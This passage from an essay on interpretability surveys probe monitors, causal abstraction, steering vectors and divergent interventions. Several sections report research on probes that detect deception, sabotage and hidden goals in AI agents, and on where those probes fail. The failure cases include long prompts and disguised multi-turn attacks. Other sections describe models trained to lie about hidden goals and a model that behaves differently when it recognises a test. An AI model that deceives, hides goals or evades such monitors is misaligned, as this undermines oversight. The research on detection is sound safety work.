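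To apply the result to a network, a researcher treats its activations as X. The activations must then be an invertible function of the latent variables, which they are not if the network has discarded the temperature. Even if all the assumptions hold, the researcher learns how the activations record altitude and temperature, but not how the later layers use them. In networks A to D, for example, both hidden units equal the input x. As x changes, the activations of all four networks move along the direction (1, 1), so recordings can identify that direction. Adding it to the activations raises the output by 1 in all four, so it works as a steering vector, but it doesn't show whether the output depends on h1, h2 or both.

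### Monitors only have to predict

A probe can help flag bad outputs even if the network doesn't use the information the probe reads. The probe's readings only need to correlate with bad outputs, just as a falling barometer is useful to a sailor even though it doesn't cause the storm. The correlation can come from a common cause, as long as that cause stays in place.

Researchers usually summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A deployed monitor needs a threshold, so they also report how many bad cases it catches at a fixed false alarm rate.

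Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, labelled by whether the model had said something it believed to be false. They then tested the probes on agents instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". Appending a question changes the input, so the method isn't purely observational, but it doesn't edit any activations. On one set of tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions without its reasoning. The gap was wider at a strict threshold that gave 1% false alarms. For the largest Qwen model, a probe at that threshold caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began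 than the language model Kimi K3 did. The researchers set the threshold on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could differ in practice.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases at strict thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns. When the threshold allowed 1%, it caught 18.9%. The best probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false alarm rate, while the best language-model baseline found 55%. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, then in every 100,000 conversations that probe would flag 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and about 1,000 others.

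The *AgentDecept* result also shows that a monitor can work well while revealing little about the system it watches. Gemini produced the runs, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, which read the runs afterwards. The probe predicted Gemini's deception without access to Gemini's internals, so its success can't be evidence about them.

The main danger for a monitor is a change in the inputs. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts, because averaging diluted the signal from the harmful passage. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It missed 8.58% of short attacks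 and 3.03% of long ones, although its training data contained no long prompts. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues found and fixed this failure by testing on longer prompts; it did not come from confusing correlation with causation. Other shifts in the input were harder to handle, and the selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42.46% of those that another model had disguised as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier on the same prompts, missed 13.51% and 20.65% respectively, but at more than 10,000 times the cost. The researchers got the lowest error by using the probe for clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model.

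A monitor for rare misbehaviour may also have few examples to learn from. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten positive examples of spam or dishonesty. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average compared with training on equal numbers of each. When they moved the spam probes from emails to text messages, the extra negatives slightly lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so probes may do worse on subtler misbehaviour.

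None of this justifies editing the network based on what a monitor detects. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, fitted directions for three behaviours in one eight-billion-parameter model. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression gave the better detector, but the difference between the class averages gave the better steering vector. The pattern reversed for sycophancy. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) accordingly treats any accuracy gained from a model's internals as predictive value, not as evidence of a causal state.

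### Judging a method by its results

Neel Nanda and his colleagues generalise this attitude in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but were disappointed by the progress. They now recommend choosing a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that tracks some larger goal, and trying the simplest methods first. If a probe solves the task, it is good enough, and a more elaborate method is justified only if it does better.

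Their main example is their work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For much of 2024 they measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, but say they learned little from these metrics about whether the method was useful. Proxy tasks were more informative. For instance, they had predicted that probes built on SAE features would generalize better to unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. They still consider SAEs useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

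The pragmatic position allows intervention as well as observation, and its opening example is an edit to a model. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, largely because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. Nanda and his colleagues add that the hard part of such work is verifying that a change in behaviour reflects awareness of the test rather than a side effect of the edit.

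Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider claim only if it rules out rival explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail at the real goal. They argue, for example, that SAE probes performed poorly on unfamiliar data because the training data had not determined which features should generalise. Google DeepMind concedes much of this in its post, warning that a lie detector which only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

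The reply seems right, but it supports better proxies as much as it supports theorems. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, studied models that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true of the other. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, yet a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, so it can't have relied on the wording. It might still have detected which model produced the activations. But probes also separated false denials of a model's own goal from true denials of other goals within a single model, with AUROCs above 0.9 for five of the eight models.

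Both results could come from a probe that merely responds to subjects on which the model received special training. One further model helps test this possibility. It has the same weights for every user, but steers customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, only if its instructions describe the user as an enterprise customer. At a threshold with 2% false alarms, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users, for whom the model behaves as if it had no such goal. The AUROC for free users was still 0.75, so the subject may account for some of the signal. Across the eight models, asking the models directly and comparing the probabilities of their possible answers worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

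## The case that interventions still leave many explanations open

Even if a network responds to every patch as a proposed algorithm predicts, that doesn't prove the network works the way the algorithm does. A different algorithm, with a different alignment map, might have passed the same tests.

How easily different algorithms can fit the same network depends on which maps between algorithm and network the researcher allows. Distributed alignment search (DAS) originally used only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any invertible function and proved that, under mild assumptions, every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it.

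### Relabelling the states of a network

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images meet this condition.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it without a tie.
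4. The network is big enough for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own unit, in an order that respects the order of the computation, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some invertible map gives an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The theorem covers patches that use values recorded on other inputs, including values from runs that were themselves patched, but not arbitrary values set by hand. Sutter and colleagues also prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability one. The third assumption can fail for models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice.

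A two-bit task shows how the proof works. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and the task is to output "true" only when both are 1. The network's hidden units copy the inputs, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.5. This network plainly doesn't use the following roundabout algorithm. The algorithm first computes D, which records whether the inputs differ, and then outputs "true" if x₁ is 1 and the inputs don't differ.

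To align the two, the researcher gives each hidden state a new pair of coordinates, a and b:

| Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | New coordinates (a, b) | Do the inputs differ? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | No |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2) | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | No |

The researcher interprets a as D, reading 2 and 3 as "differ" and 1 and 4 as "match". The spare coordinate b stores a second record of the whole input.

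If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (1, 1), swapping a gives (4, 3). No input produces these coordinates, so the researcher may pair them with any unused hidden state. The algorithm now has x₁ = 1 from the base and "match" from the source, so it answers "true". The researcher therefore picks a hidden state where the network also answers "true", such as (1, 0.8). Of the 16 pairs of base and source, 12 give coordinates that no input produces. Three of these require a "true" state and nine require a "false" one, and there are infinitely many unused states of both kinds. The finished map is invertible and passes all 16 tests.

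The network never computed whether its inputs differ. The researcher worked out the right answer to every swap in advance and built those answers into the map. The general proof repeats this layer by layer. Countable inputs produce only countably many new coordinates, while the possible activations are uncountable, so unused activations always remain.

The example also allows infinitely many successful maps, since other unused states would have worked just as well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that the map between a given network and a given algorithm isn't unique. Agreement under matching interventions therefore doesn't establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

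No linear map passes the 16 tests. Patching through a linear map shifts the hidden state by an amount that depends only on the difference between source and base. Patching from (0, 0) into (1, 0) must raise h₁ + h₂ to turn "false" into "true", while patching from (0, 1) into (1, 1) must lower it to turn "true" into "false". The difference between source and base is the same in both cases, so the same shift would have to both raise and lower h₁ + h₂, which is impossible.

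### Alignments with untrained networks

The theorem proves that a map exists but doesn't show whether anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore ran DAS using invertible neural networks of various sizes as the maps.

The first experiment used a small network trained on the equality task from the original DAS experiments. Given two pairs of items, the network answers yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that first computes the two equalities dropped substantially at the third layer, so a researcher might have concluded that the network stores the equalities in its earlier layers. With the more flexible maps, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights, on a task with only two possible answers.

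The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. If a prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Patching that variable from another prompt should make the model name the other person.

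The flexible maps reached perfect IIA on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA throughout training, including at the start. Linear maps approached perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

These results go beyond the theorem, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task. The map, an eight-layer network, probably solves it instead. An untrained transformer's activations still differ according to which names appear and in what order, and the map can learn to turn those differences into the right answer. Powerful probes have the same problem, since they can also learn the task themselves.

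On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues failed to find an algorithm whose intermediate variable is an exact copy of the first item. IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although further tests suggested that the activations do contain the item. The researchers attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their maps.

### Which maps and interventions should count

One response is to test whether a map works on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't guarantee this, and they describe the maps in the proof as extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on prompts with one set of names and tested it on prompts with entirely different names, IIA was low. A researcher who ran this test would have rejected the alignment, but an ordinary held-out test would not have been enough, because the maps generalised to new prompts with familiar names.

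Another response is to allow only linear maps. The two-bit example shows that this excludes some bad alignments, and the Pythia results suggest that linear maps track what a model has learned. But the restriction needs a justification, because an experiment that permits only linear maps will miss any variables the network stores non-linearly, and so can't rule such variables out. Researchers have found non-linear codes in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for their own results but say they can't formally justify this preference. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task.

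Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that the notion of implementation is trivial if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones. Geiger and colleagues accept much of this conclusion. They hold that a network does implement any algorithm that fits it under some map, because the map can be reliably used to control the network by specifying which edit will produce which result. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

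A circuit for the equality task illustrates the difference. One unit determines whether the first two items match, but nothing uses its result. A second unit computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies that answer. Even so, a suitable map aligns the circuit with the algorithm that compares the pairs separately and then combines the results. The corresponding edits are strange because they must rewrite what the second unit computes, not just change its value.

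Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child can do the equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, they should also manage with arrows pointing up and down, provided they can tell the arrows apart. A map fitted to the old inputs can't be used to predict what the child will do with arrows. This response seems the most useful of the three, because some rival explanations will fail when tested on new inputs. How many fail depends on how different the new inputs are from the old ones.

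The word "intervention" raises a similar difficulty. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, imagine someone who believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. An experimenter does something that makes B equal 5 every time, but A, which used to vary around 0, now always equals 1. The believer replies that the experimenter must have intervened on A as well. If only actions that do not affect A count as interventions on B, the prediction can never fail.

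Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, on this natural reading, any causal model that fits the observations is automatically right about interventions. They also prove that no reading can both avoid this circularity and satisfy their four intuitive requirements. They then examine five readings that give up some of the requirements and so allow an experiment to refute a model.

This problem arises when a researcher intervenes on a concept, but not when they edit a raw activation. In the two-bit example, "setting D" has no meaning without the map. If a researcher chooses a map because it makes a set of patches succeed, the success of those patches is not evidence for the algorithm. The evidence has to come from patches that weren't used to choose the map.

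### Linear maps that join unrelated features

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add one unit that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything, but a linear map can still make it look as though the subject's gender controls the verb.

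In an example with invented numbers, the inert unit is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". A second coordinate is −0.5 for any singular subject, and the model uses a plural verb when that coordinate is positive. The state is therefore (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman". A researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees and patches the coordinate whose axis lies halfway between the original two, with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source. The patch turns the difference of 2 in the inert unit into a shift of 1 in both original coordinates. The patched state is (0, 0.5), so the model uses a plural verb.

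Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can produce one under three conditions. One direction in the activations must separate the inputs by some property, and another must steer the output. The inputs must also form groups that are tight and well separated compared with how far the activations must move to change the output. They prove a similar result for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

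To look for parasite features in real models, they used maps that rotate the activations and then apply any invertible linear transformation to two of the coordinates. These maps are only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In Pythia-1B, such maps made verbs follow the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

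The second case tested a more plausible hypothesis from an interpretability benchmark, that Llama-3.1-8B stores a "carry the one" variable when it adds numbers such as 27 and 64. If so, replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found something that behaved like one.

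Three further results suggest that the model doesn't use it:

- The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For genuine number agreement, the two directions lined up.
- Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%.
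- The same carry signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying never does.

The second result is weaker than it looks, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The definition of a parasite feature also requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term Sutter, Yao and colleagues say they use informally. The third result is harder to dismiss. If a map can also make the carry signal add a number other than 10, then making it add 10 is poor evidence that the model carries.

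### Different steering vectors with the same effect

The problem takes a simpler form with steering vectors, which involve no algorithm or alignment map. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that when a vector makes a model more polite, many other vectors would have had the same effect. Researchers nevertheless often say that such a vector represents politeness.

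Let h be the activations at one layer and o(h) the scores that the model then gives to each possible next token. For a small steering strength α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how quickly each score changes as each activation changes. Suppose some non-zero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

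Network C outputs the average of its two hidden units, so J = (½, ½), and v₀ = (−1, 1) satisfies Jv₀ = 0. Adding 1 to either h₁ or h₂ alone raises the output by exactly ½, so no measurement of the output can show which unit a researcher steered.

It is less clear how many such directions there are in a language model. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every activation. Since it has far more rows than columns, its shape doesn't guarantee that any v₀ exists. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if Jv₀ is zero on all of them, which the proof doesn't establish.

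Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ineffective directions indirectly, from how activations vary across 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. However, if each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can't reveal variation along more than 200 directions. The network may also respond strongly to changes along directions in which its activations don't normally vary. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions they counted as ineffective satisfy Jv₀ = 0.

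They then had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B write text with a steering vector v for each of five traits, including formality and politeness, and with v plus a random vector at right angles to it. Classifiers scored the text. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

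Similar scores are evidence of equivalence only if steering changed the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that it did, and they plot the scores at several strengths, but they report no effect size for steering compared with no steering. This omission matters for their sentiment result in Llama, where they compared the usual steering vector with one extracted by principal component analysis. The two vectors pointed in substantially opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet their scores differed by only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this to show that very different vectors can be equivalent, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on the classifier. The negative sign of the cosine may also be arbitrary, because principal component analysis identifies an axis without determining which end is positive.

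Steering with v changed the models' raw token scores, but adding a vector of the same length at right angles to v moved the scores by a further 54% to 105% of the distance v had moved them. This further movement should have been close to zero if the added vector satisfied Jv₀ = 0, so the measurements count against equivalence.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the right-angled vector to v changed the token scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of equal length. But replacing v is a bigger edit, because two vectors of equal length at right angles are about 1.41 lengths apart. The ratio would therefore be about 0.71 even if the model were equally sensitive to every direction. The five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's are lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which may only mean that removing v matters more than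 adding something else.

When Jv₀ = 0, the effect of steering can't single out one vector as the model's representation of politeness. To choose among the candidates, a researcher needs a further assumption, such as the sparsity that shift autoencoders rely on. The experiments don't establish how large the set of candidates is in practice.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

An intervention can suggest the wrong function even when it involves no flexible map or choice of vectors. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They had the complete wiring diagram and could record or disable any transistor while the chip ran each of three video games.

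"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports an experiment that disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the other two. No part of the chip is specific to a game. Its transistors carry out small general operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, and the games differ in which operations they need in order to start. A neuroscientist who interpreted this pattern as they would in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

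Each result correctly described what happens when someone removes that transistor during that game. The label "Donkey Kong transistor" also implies that other programs can run without it. Any other program that depended on the same operation would have shown the label to be wrong.

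## The case that an edited network is no longer the network in question

Disabling a transistor or patching a unit can put a system into a state it never reaches in normal operation. Researchers usually want to know how a network produces its outputs on ordinary inputs. If an edit creates activations that no ordinary input produces, the output may show only what the network does in an artificial situation.

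Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) state this objection most fully in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They point out that interpretability researchers rely on edited states being realistic for the model but often don't test this, even though some experiments multiply internal values by as much as 15. They call an edited state divergent if it lies outside the set of states that natural inputs of the intended class produce.

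### Why patching creates unnatural combinations

Suppose a layer has two units, and its states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. A researcher picks two of these states, a source and a base, and replaces the base's first coordinate with the source's. If the source is r to the right of the centre and the base is r above the centre, the patched state is r to the right and r above. Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r, so it is outside the disc even though both original states belong to the same class.

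Grant and colleagues also work out which shapes avoid the problem. A set is closed under patching if swapping any coordinates between any two of its members gives another member. They prove that a set is closed exactly when it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. A set with every combination is obviously closed. Conversely, if a set is closed, we can build any combination (t₁, t₂, …, t_d) of such values by starting with a member whose first coordinate is t₁, patching in t₂ from a member that has it, then t₃, and so on. Each step stays inside the set because the set is closed, so the set contains the combination.

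Among convex sets, which have no dents or gaps, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Some sets with gaps also meet it, such as the four points (±1, ±1). The hidden states of networks A to D don't meet it, because only (−1, −1) and (+1, +1) occur naturally. Distributed alignment search (DAS) patches in rotated coordinates, which would help with a tilted box but not with a disc, since a disc is the same from every angle.

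Patching is therefore sure to stay within the natural set only if each unit can vary independently of the others. That seems unlikely in a trained network, where the units all respond to the same input. But the theorem guarantees only that some patch leaves the set, and doesn't show how many do or how far they go.

### How far common edits move activations

Grant and colleagues measured this for three methods. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between a model's average activations in two conditions. They tested it in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer. For the second, they replaced 2,000 activations from one layer of the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. For the third, a variant of DAS, they compared 1,000 patched activations with natural ones.

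Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. Each edited activation had a natural counterpart that the edit was supposed to imitate. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. They say that this divergence is common, but that it doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

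Steering can change an activation by far more than the natural difference between prompts. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers among the examples. They then added a steering vector to the activation at the last token to restore the task. As a reference, they replaced that activation with the one from the correct prompt, from the chosen layer onward. In a Qwen model, steering achieved 54% of the reference effect with a vector 77 times as long as the median natural difference between the two prompts. In a Llama model, it achieved 82% with a vector 26 times as long. Vectors only as long as the natural difference had very little effect. The researchers had picked these settings because steering worked well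 in them, so the ratios may not be typical.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An edited state can be far from every natural state without that distance affecting the result. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input by a table of weights W, and the edit has accidentally added a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then v changes nothing downstream, like the ineffective directions that make steering vectors hard to identify. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless.

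Divergence is pernicious when it affects the conclusion, for example by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the computation that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. Four numbers (a, b, c, d) enter a layer with three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(b − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(a + b − c − d)

The network adds the three units to get a score, then answers "class A" if the score is above zero and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and a researcher adds this difference to the class B states to turn them into class A.

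| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the answer to "class A", so the experiment appears to succeed. But the first edit works only through unit 3, which is silent in all four natural states, so this is not how the network normally recognises class A. The second edit works through unit 1, which a natural class A state also uses, although Grant and colleagues write as if both edits depended on unit 3.

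They add that the effect disappears if one first moves the edited state to the nearest point between the two class A states, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the effect. The nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both edits, and its score is 0. However, this point is the average of the two class A states, and the network assigns it to class B. Since no natural input produces this average either, the check doesn't show much about the original edits.

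A hidden pathway can also have effects that a test misses, which Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes. They add a third class, C, and a number v that depends on the context. The score for A is now unit 1 plus unit 2 plus half of unit 3, the score for B is always 0.25, and the score for C is unit 3 plus v minus 1. After the first edit, A and B tie at 0.25 and the network's tie-breaking rule picks A, as intended. But C scores v − 0.5, so it wins whenever v is above 0.75. On natural inputs unit 3 is 0, so C can't win unless v is above 1.25. A researcher who tested the edit only in contexts where v is 0.75 or lower would miss this change. Ruling out such changes would require testing every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing several and reporting how far the edited states diverge.

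Whether divergence does harm depends on what the researcher claims. Adding a vector v with Wv = 0 to a layer's input doesn't affect the layer's output, but it can change the separate products of weights and activations that add up to that output, so it could mislead someone studying a single weight. Someone who only wants the model to answer "class A" doesn't need to care which unit produces the answer, as long as the edit keeps working, but the same edit is misleading as evidence about how the model recognises class A. Grant and colleagues therefore think no list of harmless divergences can cover every claim.

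### Keeping edits close to natural states

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem by penalising divergence while DAS learns its alignment map. They use the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant introduced in *Model Alignment Search* (2025) to compare networks when a researcher can't intervene on one of them. Suppose a patch should leave the network in a state where the algorithm's first variable is true and its second is false. The researcher collects natural activations from inputs for which this holds and averages them to get a target, h_CL. If ĥ is the patched activation, the loss is

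½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual DAS objective.

In a Llama-based model with seven billion parameters, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The experiment needed extra generated inputs because the original dataset contained few natural examples with the required combinations of values.

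They then replaced the usual objective with a version of the loss that penalises divergence only in the coordinates that DAS had identified as causal. They applied it to artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 of noise. The distance along the meaningful coordinates fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The maps also worked better on classes outside their training data. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence went with lower accuracy on unfamiliar classes and accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. These runs used three training objectives, though, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between them.

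The loss has two weaknesses as a remedy. First, it reduces all divergence without targeting the pernicious kind, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) also notes, and a short move can still activate a hidden pathway. Second, its target is an average, which can itself be an unnatural state. The three-unit network classifies the average class A state as "class B", so pulling edits towards that average would pull them towards the wrong answer.

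Others have tried to make steering follow the shape of natural activations. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns a curved surface from recorded activations and steers along it instead of in a straight line. It also measures how far the resulting outputs stray from plausible ones.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had this argument earlier. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with a drug, the rats performed very badly. Rats whose motor cortex they had permanently destroyed could still do the task five to ten days later, without any practice in between. One rat went through both procedures and showed the same contrast. Taken alone, the drug result would suggest that the motor cortex carries out the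 skill.

Zebra finches gave a similar result. Drugging a brain area called Nif made the birds' songs degenerate into something like the babbling of young birds. After permanent damage to Nif, the songs were close to normal when singing resumed two days later. To find out why, the researchers studied HVC, which receives signals from Nif and is thought to generate the timing of the song. They recorded HVC in four birds before and after destroying Nif on one side. Its activity changed sharply at first, then returned to its old pattern over about three days, while the song recovered by the second day.

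Otchy and colleagues conclude that HVC can produce the song without Nif but is disrupted by the sudden loss of Nif's input. They call such an input permissive, whereas an instructive input supplies information the behaviour needs. A nearly constant unit in an artificial network could also be permissive, since zero ablation might wreck the output when mean ablation would not. Fixed weights don't readjust as HVC seems to, so waiting a few days won't show that a researcher has mistaken a permissive unit for an instructive one. The researcher would have to compare several replacement values or retrain the network without the unit.

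Silencing some cells can also activate others that were quiet, which resembles a hidden pathway. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers silenced hippocampal neurons that had been active in a place where animals received cocaine. A different group of previously quiet neurons then became active.

After these results, neuroscientists kept using interventions but interpreted them more carefully. In Reardon's news report *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015), Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of controlling neurons with light, comments that any manipulation may show only part of what is happening.

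In *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, Jazayeri and Afraz (2017) call the activity patterns that occur during a task the intrinsic manifold. They compare the experimenter to a Martian who can move every atom in a clock. Moving atoms at random would teach the Martian very little. It is better to turn a whole cogwheel, which keeps its atoms in place relative to one another but moves them relative to the rest of the clock.

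They argue that an edit outside the manifold is most misleading when it has no effect. The area might be irrelevant, or the experimenter might have changed too few neurons or pushed the right neurons into a pattern that other areas can't decode. They cite an experiment in which silencing the premotor cortex on one side of a mouse's brain left the activity that prepares a movement intact, but silencing both sides disrupted it, apparently because each side can compensate for the other.

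A selective effect, by contrast, can be informative even if the edit is unnatural. Jazayeri and Afraz give the example of an experiment that cooled HVC in songbirds. The song slowed but otherwise kept its form, which is good evidence that HVC controls the tempo, even though HVC doesn't normally run at that speed. Keeping an edit on the manifold is also technically hard in a brain, and *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* still describes it as an emerging challenge.

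### Why informative edits have to break correlations

Jazayeri and Afraz also observe that an edit can be natural for the neurons it changes and still be unnatural for the brain as a whole, because it breaks their usual correlations with all the other neurons. This leads to the best reply to the objection, which is that in an artificial network, one can show that an edit has to break these correlations to be informative.

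Let s(x) be everything that the later layers receive when the input is x. In a transformer, this is the residual stream after some layer, at every position in the text. Let g be the computation that the later layers perform, so the output is g(s(x)). Now suppose an edit changes the whole state to s*, and some natural input x* produces exactly that state. Then

g(s*) = g(s(x*))

and the right-hand side is the network's ordinary output on x*. The researcher could have run x* without editing anything. At most, the edit reveals what the network does on an input that nobody had tried yet.

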